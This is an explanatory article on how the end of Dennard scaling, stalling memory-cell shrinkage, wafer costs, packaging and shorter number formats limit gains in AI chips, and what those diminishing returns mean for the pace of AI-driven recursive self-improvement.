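# Diminishing returns from improving one kind of computing hardware, and what they imply for the speed of recursive self-improvement

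## What a hardware paradigm is, and three meanings of diminishing returns

A hardware paradigm is a family of computing devices that work in the same physical way. Nearly every processor in use today belongs to the paradigm of digital silicon circuits, which hold information as electric charge and lose the energy of that charge as heat when they switch. Engineers have refined this technology for more than half a century, and each improvement has taken more research than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. This pattern matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence because AI systems run on these chips, and because some researchers expect AI systems to take over improving the chips. Whether progress would then speed up or stall depends in part on how much harder the next improvement is to find, and on how much improvement the technology still allows.

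### Transistors, chips and Moore's law

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow along a channel between two other terminals. A handful of transistors wired together can compute a simple logical function such as "and" or "or", and about 300 can multiply two very short numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a thin piece of silicon on which a factory prints transistors and their wiring together. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on about eight square centimetres.

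Every few years, chip makers introduce a new manufacturing process that prints smaller features. Each new process is called a process generation, or "node". Nodes are named after lengths in nanometres (billionths of a metre), but the names are only labels. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the spacing between transistor gates in a "3-nanometre" process as 48 nanometres.

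The best-known description of this progress began as an argument about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that each component gets cheaper as more of them share one piece of silicon and one package, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each. That number was 50 in 1965. Moore saw that it had been doubling every year and extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975.

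The extrapolation came true, and in 1975 Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law now usually means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. The law does not follow from any physical principle. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short account of the law's origin, says the prediction became self-fulfilling because the industry adopted it as a target and its engineers worked to meet it.

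AI depends on chips more directly than most software does. Developers train a model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations over data, and much of the recent gain in ability has come from running more of them. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Part of that growth comes from buying more chips and part from buying better ones, and separating the two requires a measure of how good a chip is.

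### Measuring a chip

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The energy it takes depends on how many binary digits (bits) the numbers have. Ho and colleagues assume that, in the ideal case, this energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Comparing two chips therefore means little unless both use the same number format.

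FLOP per joule measures arithmetic per unit of energy. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second using 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> per joule. FLOP per dollar measures arithmetic per unit of money. The same chip sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and Ho and colleagues estimate that running it for five years would cost a US industrial customer about $3,000 in electricity.

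Those two sums show why the measures can change at different rates. Doubling the chip's energy efficiency would cut its lifetime cost by less than 5 per cent, while halving its purchase price would cut that cost by almost half. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to engineering. In Epoch AI's figures for 2024, a dollar spent on the H20, which Nvidia cut down for sale in China under American export rules, bought about a third as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. A dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought more than six times as much as on the H100, partly because Google gets its own chips at close to production cost, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's margin.

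Over longer periods the two measures have improved at more similar rates. Leading AI chips have become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which models the cost of AI-generated content, puts the energy for a trillion 16-bit operations at 14.14 joules on Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and 0.44 joules on its B200 of 2024, and finds that price fell at a comparable rate. Performance per dollar across all AI chips sold rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, but unevenly. It rose almost not at all until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new Nvidia generation took over the market. A year or two of data on FLOP per dollar is therefore poor evidence about the state of the technology.

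A limit on FLOP per joule eventually limits FLOP per dollar too, as long as energy prices stay flat, because users would still pay for electricity even if chips were free.

### The present paradigm

Almost all present processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits. CMOS pairs transistors of opposite types, so that when one conducts, the other blocks. As a result, a CMOS circuit draws little current at rest and uses most of its energy when it switches.

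To calculate how good such chips can get, Ho and colleagues had to decide what counts as the same technology. Their appendix gives five criteria:

- Logic is digital. Analog devices, which compute with continuous quantities, fall outside.
- Electric charge represents the state of the computation. This excludes devices that use the spin of electrons, and also connections that carry data as light.
- Operations are mostly irreversible: the circuit discards information as it works, and physics sets a minimum amount of heat for every bit it erases (the Landauer limit). Circuits that recover their charge for reuse fall outside.
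- Memory and logic are separate, and data travel between them. This excludes designs that compute inside the memory itself.
- The chip contains no engineered nanomaterials, such as wires made of carbon nanotubes. Ordinary silicon with added impurities stays in.

The list follows the industry technology roadmap's division between "More Moore" and "Beyond CMOS", but it also reflects what the three researchers could calculate. The boundary is partly a convention. A chip with optical connections between otherwise ordinary silicon parts would fail one criterion and meet the other four, and it is unclear whether most engineers would call that a new paradigm. Any ceiling derived from these criteria applies only to chips that meet them all.

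Large changes can happen within a paradigm. For decades transistors were flat, with the gate lying on top of the channel. As engineers shortened the channel, the gate controlled it less well, and current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. In the early 2000s, the industry projected that this leakage would overtake every other use of power in a processor by the end of the decade. The worry was reasonable, since Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors with leakage typical of flat ones would waste about 520 watts before doing any arithmetic, most of an H100's power budget.

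In the 2010s manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. With the leakage researchers measured in one FinFET, the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a watt. The new shape removed the leakage barrier, but a FinFET chip still meets all five criteria, as its predecessors did. A forecaster who had predicted that leakage would end the paradigm would have been wrong by at least a decade.

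### Three claims under one name

"Diminishing returns" in computing can mean that gains get harder to find, that individual sources of gain run out, or that the technology has a limit. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The claim that gains get harder to find means that research productivity, the percentage improvement a unit of research effort yields in a year, is falling. Progress can still be exponential at a steady rate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the first doubling of chip quality takes 100 researcher-years and each later doubling takes twice as much work as the last. One field keeps a staff of 50, while another starts with 50 and doubles its staff each time chip quality doubles.

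| Doubling of quality | Work needed (researcher-years) | Time with a fixed staff of 50 | Growing staff | Time with the growing staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 2 years | 50 | 2 years |
| 2nd | 200 | 4 years | 100 | 2 years |
| 3rd | 400 | 8 years | 200 | 2 years |
| 4th | 800 | 16 years | 400 | 2 years |

Research productivity falls just as steeply in both fields. The fixed staff needs 30 years to do what the growing staff does in eight. Anyone who looked only at the second field's chips would see exponential improvement and might conclude that research had become no harder. The real industry is more like the second field, because the research effort behind Moore's law has grown about eighteenfold since the early 1970s.

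The claim that single sources of gain run out is about individual techniques. A technique tends to follow an S-curve, with slow gains while engineers learn to use it, fast gains after that, and little more once they have taken what it offers. Chips as a whole can still improve at a steady rate if new techniques begin to deliver fast gains as old ones level off. Epoch AI's hardware database shows gains from several sources. Raw operations per second have risen by about 20 per cent a year, and shorter number formats and tensor cores (circuits specialised for multiplying grids of numbers) have added further gains. Shorter formats will run out as a source of gains, because three halvings have already taken them from 32 bits to 4, and two more would leave a single bit.

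A ceiling is the best performance the paradigm can reach, however much research anyone does. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling for energy efficiency is roughly 200 times the H100's efficiency. A ceiling puts the whole technology on an S-curve of its own. The middle of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so a steady trend is weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

The historical record alone does not show which kind of diminishing returns occurred. According to measurements that Ho and colleagues cite, operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. That slowdown could mean that research effort failed to keep pace with rising difficulty, that one important technique had stopped producing gains, or that the ceiling had begun to slow progress. The distinction becomes pressing once AI systems do the research. A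 vast supply of machine labour could supply the extra effort that further gains require, and it could speed the search for new techniques when old ones stop working. It could not raise the ceiling, so it would have to find a different paradigm to get past it.

### Recursive self-improvement and its three loops

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The idea goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

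Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates this from a "speed explosion", which concerns hardware alone. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on the newest chips take over that research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series ends within four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this version in a 1996 article that he later marked obsolete. Chalmers notes that physical law forbids the infinite series, though he thinks speed might still go far beyond the human level.

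The weak point is the assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of thought. If each doubling requires twice as much thought as the last, the researchers' greater speed cancels the greater difficulty, and every doubling takes two calendar years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each requires three times as much, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. A ceiling, by contrast, leaves the early doublings unchanged and ends the series after a certain number of them.

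Good's argument has the same gap, because even if each machine can design a better successor, each step may take more effort than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the central issue. He compares it to the number of new neutrons that each neutron releases in a nuclear pile. If that number is below one, the reaction dies away; if it is slightly above one, the reaction grows gradually; and if it is well above one, the pile explodes.

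Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in which AI systems do work that raises effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, they do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories and more chips.

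The loops differ in generation time, the time one cycle takes. Training a new model takes about three months. New chip technology takes many months, because factories have to adopt it and then print a stock of new chips. Building a new factory takes years. The time also varies within the chip technology loop. A factory can often print a new chip design straight away, but an improvement to ASML's machines has to wait until ASML has built the improved machines and a chip maker has installed them.

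According to Forethought, a self-improvement loop speeds up over time if doubling the research put into it more than doubles what comes out. Historically, each doubling of research inputs to chips went with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Forethought expects a lower figure if only the thinking doubles and the laboratories and equipment do not, and a still lower one as chips approach physical limits. It also estimates that the current paradigm has room to improve by a factor of about 100, or between six and seven doublings. At the historical rate, research inputs would need to rise only about two and a half times to use up that room, so returns high enough to make the loop accelerate would also bring it quickly to the ceiling.

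When and how much the chip technology loop slows down therefore depends on how fast the cost of each gain rises, how many sources of gain remain, and how far away the ceiling is.

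## The engineering record: what shrinking transistors stopped delivering

Until the mid-2000s, most gains in chip performance came from shrinking transistors, which made chips denser, faster and more energy-efficient at the same time. The rules that explain this are known as Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. They also noticed that the voltage change needed to switch a transistor off does not shrink with its size, a limit that ended the scaling thirty years later.

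### Dennard scaling step by step

Suppose engineers divide every voltage and every length in a transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. The electric field inside the transistor, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, so electrons move through it at the same speed.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1/k² | Length and width both fall by k |
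| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | 1/k | Area falls by k², but the insulator is k times thinner |
| Current | 1/k | The channel is k times narrower and carries the same current per unit of width |
| Switching delay | 1/k | The charge to move falls by k², the current by only k |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | Energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | Each switch takes 1/k³ of the energy, but there are k times as many per second |
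| Power per unit area | 1 | k² as many transistors fit in the area, each using 1/k² of the power |

When k is 1.4, a typical step between process generations, twice as many transistors fit on the same area of silicon. Each is 40 per cent faster and needs about a third of the energy per switch, and the chip gives off no more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with k at 5, shrinking a transistor's channel from 5 micrometres to 1. After they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the small transistor's electrical behaviour closely matched the large one's.

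Manufacturers did not follow the rules exactly, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues described in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005). From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, chip makers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts so that new chips would work in existing systems. This was feasible because they were switching from an older circuit type to CMOS, which cut a processor's power to about a tenth. Voltage started to fall in step with size only after that, from 5 volts in the 0.5-micrometre process to about 1.3 volts in the 130-nanometre process of the early 2000s. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, that drop alone cut the energy of a switch about fifteenfold.

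### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold some current still leaks through, because electrons have a spread of thermal energies and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that the gate puts up. The number that can cross falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature it falls by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts at best, a figure that comes from the temperature and the charge of the electron:

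S = (k<sub>B</sub>T/q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts per factor of ten

Here k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the electron's charge. None of these depends on the transistor's size. In a chip running at 80°C, the figure is 70 millivolts.

Dennard's rules require the threshold voltage to fall along with every other voltage. If current drops tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold, a transistor with a 0.4-volt threshold leaks, when off, about 1/4,600,000 of the current it carries at the threshold. Shrinking the transistor by a factor of 1.4 lowers the threshold to 0.29 volts and multiplies that fraction by 80. After a second shrink, the fraction is about 1,800 times its original value, and the chip has four times as many transistors.

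Dennard and colleagues saw this in 1974 and considered cooling the chip, since S falls with temperature. Their fivefold shrink would have needed an absolute temperature five times lower, about 60 kelvin, and cooling that far would have disrupted the other scaling rules. They concluded that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept the leakage. For two decades it mattered little, because thresholds were still high. Ho and colleagues cite leakage of 0.01 per cent of switching power in the 1-micrometre process and roughly 10 per cent at 100 nanometres.

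Part of the rise in leakage was deliberate. A lower threshold lets a circuit reach the same speed with a lower supply voltage, which saves switching energy but increases leakage. According to Horowitz and colleagues, total energy use is lowest when leakage is about 30 per cent of switching power. Once designers reached that balance, lowering the threshold further would have wasted more energy than it saved. With the threshold fixed, cutting the supply voltage saves energy but slows the circuit. In their calculation for a simple 90-nanometre circuit, the same small gain in speed takes about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

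Supply voltages have therefore moved little since the 130-nanometre process. Ho and colleagues assume 0.65 volts in their example of a modern chip, half the level of the early 2000s. The FinFET cut leakage sharply because its better control of the channel brought real transistors closer to the 60-millivolt limit. It could not get below that limit, so it did not restart Dennard scaling.

### Slower clocks and dark silicon

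Clock speed was the first measure to visibly stop improving. Horowitz and colleagues found that frequency had been doubling with each generation, although Dennard's rules account for only a 40 per cent rise. Designers got the rest by improving circuits and splitting the work into shorter stages, so that fewer gates had to switch in each tick of the clock. Partly as a result, the power used per unit of chip area rose thirtyfold even while voltages were falling. By 2005 the rapid rise in frequency had stopped. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 gigahertz the year before. Eight more doublings would have taken it to nearly 1,000 gigahertz by about 2020, whereas the H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz.

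The H100's low frequency is partly a choice. Two circuits running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed using less energy, because each can run at a lower voltage. This only helps when the work can be split into parts that run in parallel. Neural network arithmetic splits very well, so AI lost less than most software did when clock speeds stopped rising.

The second consequence, which follows from the table above, is that a chip already at its cooling limit can no longer run all its transistors at full rate after they shrink. If voltage stays fixed while dimensions shrink by a factor of k, the energy of a switch falls only by a factor of k, because only capacitance is still shrinking. The chip still fits k² times as many transistors per unit area, so at an unchanged clock speed its power rises by a factor of k. It can therefore run only 1/k of its transistors at full rate,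 or about 70 per cent after one generation and a quarter after four. Engineers call the remainder "dark silicon". Rambus, a company that designs memory interfaces for chips, quotes a passage with the same arithmetic, in which energy efficiency for a given chip area can improve by only 40 per cent per generation. Rambus dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to between 2005 and 2007, somewhat after voltages first stalled.

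Few chips leave three quarters of their transistors idle. Designers instead lower the clock speed, give more of the area to memory, which switches less often, or add specialised circuits that take turns. The calculation is better read as a measure of how much designers lost when voltage scaling ended.

### Wires

Wires were a weakness of Dennard scaling even while it worked. When a wire's length, width and thickness all shrink by a factor of k, its cross-section shrinks by k², so its resistance rises by k. Its capacitance falls by k, and since its delay depends on resistance times capacitance, the delay does not change. The transistors become k times faster, so wire delay makes up a growing share of the circuit's total delay.

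A wire that crosses the whole chip does worse. The chip does not shrink, so the wire stays the same length while its cross-section falls by a factor of k², which raises its resistance by the same factor. Its capacitance hardly changes, so the delay also rises by about k². With k at 1.4, the delay roughly doubles every generation unless designers make the wire thicker or insert amplifiers along it. Dennard and colleagues also warned that a metal conducts less well once the wire is about as thin as the distance an electron travels between collisions, so the narrowest wires have more resistance than these rules predict.

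Wires also take a growing share of the energy. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 measurement in which wires accounted for about half of a processor's switching power, and they think the share has probably risen since. In their table of present-day energy use, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10<sup>-15</sup> joules) and sending one bit across a chip takes 600. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip therefore takes about 64 times as much energy as computing with it, and better transistors don't reduce the energy used in the wires.

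One of the newest manufacturing techniques addresses a wiring problem that the 1974 paper listed. As wires shrink, the supply voltage falls but the voltage lost along the power lines stays constant, so the loss takes up a larger share of the supply. TSMC's A16 process makes the one-time change of moving the power lines to the back of the silicon, where they can be thicker and leave the front free for signals. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), summarizing TSMC's paper, reports that A16 is 8 to 10 per cent faster than the previous process or uses 15 to 20 per cent less power.

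### Memory cells

Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory that normally uses six transistors for each bit. SRAM cells once shrank along with other circuits. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* reported that the cell in TSMC's N5 process, which entered production in 2020, measured 0.021 square micrometres. TSMC's first 3-nanometre process shrank the cell by 5 per cent, but the later, more widely used N3E returned to 0.021. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gives the same size for TSMC's N2 and Intel's rival 18A process. Chip makers still fitted somewhat more memory into each square millimetre by shrinking the circuits around the cells.

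The parts of a chip that do not shrink limit how much denser the whole chip can become. When TSMC quotes a density for a whole chip, it assumes 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analog circuits, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*. N3E packs logic 1.6 times as densely as N5. If the other half of the chip stays the same size, the whole chip shrinks to 81 per cent of its N5 area, a density gain of only 1.23 times. Even if the logic took up no space, the chip's density would only double.

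SRAM cells are shrinking again, though WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) asked in its subtitle whether the industry had just witnessed the death of SRAM. According to Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026), the cell in TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will measure less than 0.017 square micrometres, a reduction of 19 per cent in eight years. That is much slower than under Dennard's rules, which would have halved the cell's area in each generation.

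### The newest processes compared with the 1990s

TSMC publishes the gains it expects from each process relative to an earlier one. A designer can take the full gain in speed, the full reduction in power, or part of each.

| Process and comparison | Production | More speed at the same power | Or less power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 over N16 | 2018 | up to 30% | 55% | 3× (logic) |
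| N3E over N5 | 2023 | about 20% | over 30% | 1.6× (logic) |
| N2 over N3E | 2025 | 10–15% | 25–30% | up to 1.2× (logic) |
| A16 over N2P | 2026 | 8–10% | 15–20% | up to 1.1× (whole chip) |
| A14 over N2 | 2028 | up to 15% | up to 30% | over 1.2× (logic) |

The step from N16 to N7 covers two generations because it skips a 10-nanometre process. Most customers are likely to use N2P, an improved version of N2. A14 improves less on N2P than on N2, with 14 per cent more speed or 23 per cent less power, according to a TSMC presentation reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). TSMC (2026) plans to follow A14 with A13 in 2029, reducing the area by 6 per cent.

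In the late 1990s, when voltage was falling with size, an ideal new generation gave both 40 per cent more speed and twice the density, with no increase in heat. A designer who kept the old speed would have saved about 64 per cent of the power per transistor, roughly twice the saving TSMC claims for N2 or A14. Generations also came faster. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes a new one every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years after that. *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* (Jacobs) notes that N2 entered production in the last quarter of 2025. That was more than two years after N3E was due, and A14 will take almost three years more.

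Density growth has slowed the most. Density kept growing quickly after Dennard scaling ended, rising threefold from N16 to N7. At a gain of 1.2 times every two and a half years or so, which is about 8 per cent a year, logic density takes around nine years to double, compared with the two years Moore forecast in 1975.

Slow growth in density keeps the dark silicon problem from getting worse, because manufacturers no longer add transistors faster than they cut the power each one uses. From N16 to N7, the number of transistors in a given area tripled while each used 45 per cent as much power, so a square millimetre of logic running at the old speed used about 35 per cent more power. From N2 to A14, the number will grow by a factor of 1.2 while each transistor uses 70 per cent as much power, so the same area will use about 16 per cent less.

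These figures are one manufacturer's targets, and rival processes with similar names can differ in density. The analysis firm TechInsights estimates 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's N2, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 2-nanometre process, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. TSMC's two main competitors are therefore about a quarter behind it in density and can still make some gains that TSMC has already made.

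### What a smaller transistor costs

Moore argued in 1965 that denser chips make each transistor cheaper. Whether they still do depends on the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once. PhoneArena's *TSMC officially enters the 2nm chipset realm* repeats unconfirmed reports that TSMC charges $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer and $20,000 for a 3-nanometre one, and that a factory producing 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion. Spread over five years of full production, the cost of the factory alone is about $9,300 per wafer.

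If those prices are right, a wafer costs 50 per cent more and holds only 15 to 20 per cent more transistors, so each transistor has become 25 to 30 per cent more expensive. In the 1990s, density doubled with each step, so the cost per transistor would have risen only if the price of a wafer had more than doubled. The argument that cost per transistor has stalled or begun to rise does not depend on the exact prices, because at the density gains TSMC now reports, any increase in wafer price above about 20 per cent makes each transistor more expensive.

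However, part of the price increase may be profit rather than higher costs, because TSMC leads its competitors and has more orders than it can easily fill. New processes also start out expensive and get cheaper per working chip as defects become rarer. A 2-nanometre transistor can also run 15 per cent faster, so a buyer who uses that extra speed pays only about 13 per cent more for the same amount of computing. Customers still seem to want the newest processes. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that A14 had attracted more customers than N2 had at the same stage.

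Customers must also pay to design chips for a new process, and TSMC's product range suggests that they try to avoid this expense. The company plans a last 2-nanometre version, N2U, for 2028, and customers will be able to move N2P designs to it without large-scale rework. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's plans, calls this compatibility very important when wafer prices may rise by up to another 20 per cent in a year. A16, by contrast, needs extra design work because its power lines are on the back of the chip, and so far only makers of AI chips want it.

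Higher wafer prices also affect AI chips less than other products. 大原 (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*, a Japanese article on TSMC's future transistors, calculates that a wafer holds 93 chips of 20 by 30 millimetres, of which about 53 would be free of defects. At $30,000 a wafer, the silicon for each working chip costs about $570. An H100 is somewhat larger and sold for about $30,000. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin make up most of that price, so if the cost per transistor stopped falling, it would affect phones long before it had much effect on FLOP per dollar in AI.

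### Stacking and packaging

The engineering record shows which gains ended and gives a physical reason why the gains from lowering voltage will not return in ordinary transistors. It cannot show that nothing will replace the lost gains. Manufacturers say they have already found a replacement by improving the package, which joins several chips together, as well as the transistor.

A lithography machine can print a chip of at most about 8.5 square centimetres, an area known as one reticle. TSMC now makes packages with an area of 5.5 reticles. For 2028 it plans a 14-reticle package with room for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory, and for 2029 a wafer-sized system of 40 reticles. It will also bond one A14 chip on top of another. If these plans hold, the area in one package will grow about sevenfold in three years, far more than any recent improvement in density.

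Most of that growth comes from using more silicon. Ten processors in a package do ten times the work of one, but they also use about ten times the power and ten times the wafer area, so adding processors doesn't improve FLOP per joule or FLOP per dollar much. The main saving is in the energy used to move data between chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that sending a bit off a chip takes 1,000 to 10,000 femtojoules, compared with 600 across a chip, and placing chips side by side or stacking them can avoid some of the difference. TSMC says that placing optical links inside the package halves the power of the connection compared with a plug-in module. Designers can also put SRAM on a separate chip made with an older, cheaper process, since the newer one barely shrinks it. Stacked processors are harder to cool, because two layers of hot circuits have to lose their heat through the same surface.

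Stacking the transistors themselves would raise density more directly. TSMC is working on a design called CFET, which places the two opposite transistors of a CMOS pair one above the other, and 大原 reports that the company has demonstrated a working CFET SRAM cell. TSMC currently plans to introduce CFET after A12, which is due in 2029. CFET could save much of the area without making any feature smaller, but it would not change the 60-millivolt limit.

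The industry's strongest figure is for energy efficiency, which TSMC claimed at a 2024 conference had improved more than 140-fold between its 28-nanometre process and N2, according to SemiWiki. TSMC's figures for individual processes account for much less. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node* reports energy savings of 55 per cent from N16 to N7 and 30 per cent from N7 to N5. N3E then saved about 34 per cent and N2 another 30, according to TSMC's own paper on N2. Together, these savings make a circuit running at constant speed about seven times as efficient. The step from 28 to 16 nanometres would have had to supply the remaining factor of 20, which is not plausible. A sevenfold improvement over roughly ten years is 21 per cent a year, about half the 40 per cent a year that Epoch AI measured for leading AI chips. The rest of the improvement in those chips came mainly from changes in how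 designers use the transistors, such as specialised circuits and shorter number formats.

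## Gains from chip design and why each can be used only once

Nvidia's 2012 K20X chip performed about 4 trillion operations per second when running a trained neural network, a task known as inference. The H100 performs up to 4,000 trillion. In his 2023 talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes this thousandfold gain to four sources, whose factors multiply together.

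| Source | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | about 16× | Numbers went from 32 bits to 8 |
| Complex instructions | about 12.5× | One instruction starts many multiplications |
| Manufacturing process | about 2.5× | From "28-nanometre" to "5-nanometre" |
| Sparsity | about 2× | The chip skips half of the model's weights |

The factor of 2.5 credited to the manufacturing process is surprisingly small, and it probably understates the contribution, because a 28-nanometre chip could not have held as many multipliers as the H100 does. Even so, most of the gain came from changes in design. Engineers can make each change only once, and then they need another idea. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own article about the talk, Merritt contrasts this with the previous generation of engineers, who could mostly rely on transistors getting smaller and faster. Dally's research group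 at Nvidia has more than 300 people.

### Parallel units and matrix instructions

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The multiplications do not depend on each other, so a chip can do thousands at once. As Dally points out, this parallelism makes a chip faster but not more efficient, since a thousand multipliers use a thousand times as much energy as one.

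The efficiency came from cutting the work a processor does besides arithmetic. Before it can compute anything, a processor has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In one ordinary ARM processor, an instruction takes about 250 picojoules (a picojoule is 10<sup>-12</sup> joules), while adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 picojoules. Graphics chips are simpler and have an overhead of about 30 picojoules, but that is still 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add.

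Nvidia's tensor cores, introduced with the V100 in 2017, spread the overhead over a whole block of multiplications. The overhead is still 30 picojoules, but a matrix instruction for 8-bit numbers uses 160 picojoules on arithmetic. Total energy has therefore fallen from 21 times the arithmetic energy to about 1.2 times, a roughly eighteenfold saving. Removing the remaining overhead would save only another 16 per cent.

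Chip area is also close to a limit, because the H100 nearly fills the largest area a lithography machine can print as one chip. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, joins two such chips in one package.

### Shorter numbers

Chips multiply numbers much as schoolchildren do, by multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding up the results. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 digit products, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 256. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the size and energy use of the multiplier circuit to about a quarter.

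| Bits | Distinct values | Digit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 1,024 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 8 | 256 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

Measurements that Dally cites for a 45-nanometre process fit this rule well. Halving the width of integers twice, from 32 bits to 8, cuts the energy of a multiplication from 3.1 picojoules to 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. Halving floating-point numbers from 32 bits to 16 saves slightly less, cutting the energy from 3.7 picojoules to 1.1, because some of their bits store an exponent, which the chip adds instead of multiplying.

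Shorter numbers save less in the rest of the chip than in the multiplier. Halving their length roughly halves the energy an adder needs and halves the bits that memory and wires have to carry. In practice, it roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. The H100, for example, performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. By that measure, going from 32 bits to 8 gives a factor of 4, whereas Dally's factor of 16 matches the saving in the multiplier alone. One could reasonably attribute less of the same thousandfold total to number formats and more to extra transistors.

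The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 cut the number of digit products by a factor of 64. The two remaining halvings, from 4 bits to 1, could cut it by at most another factor of 16 and would raise throughput about fourfold. Whether AI developers can use these halvings depends on how much accuracy the models lose.

Neural networks tolerate rounding because each output is a sum of many products, and the errors partly cancel. With 4 bits, however, individual errors get large. On a scale of whole numbers, 1.5 must be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33 per cent. A 4-bit floating-point format reduces the worst error to 13 per cent, and a logarithmic format, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, reduces it to 9 per cent. Nvidia's researchers also gave every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that the sixteen available values cover only the range the group needs.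 With this method, a test chip ran BERT, a language model from 2018, using 4-bit numbers with negligible loss of accuracy.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and running a finished model is easier at low precision than training one. The scale factors also take up space. If 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, each 4-bit number occupies 4.5 bits. At 2 bits, the same scale factor would increase storage by a quarter, and each number would have only four possible values. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, and that there is little or no room to go below the 4- and 8-bit formats now in use.

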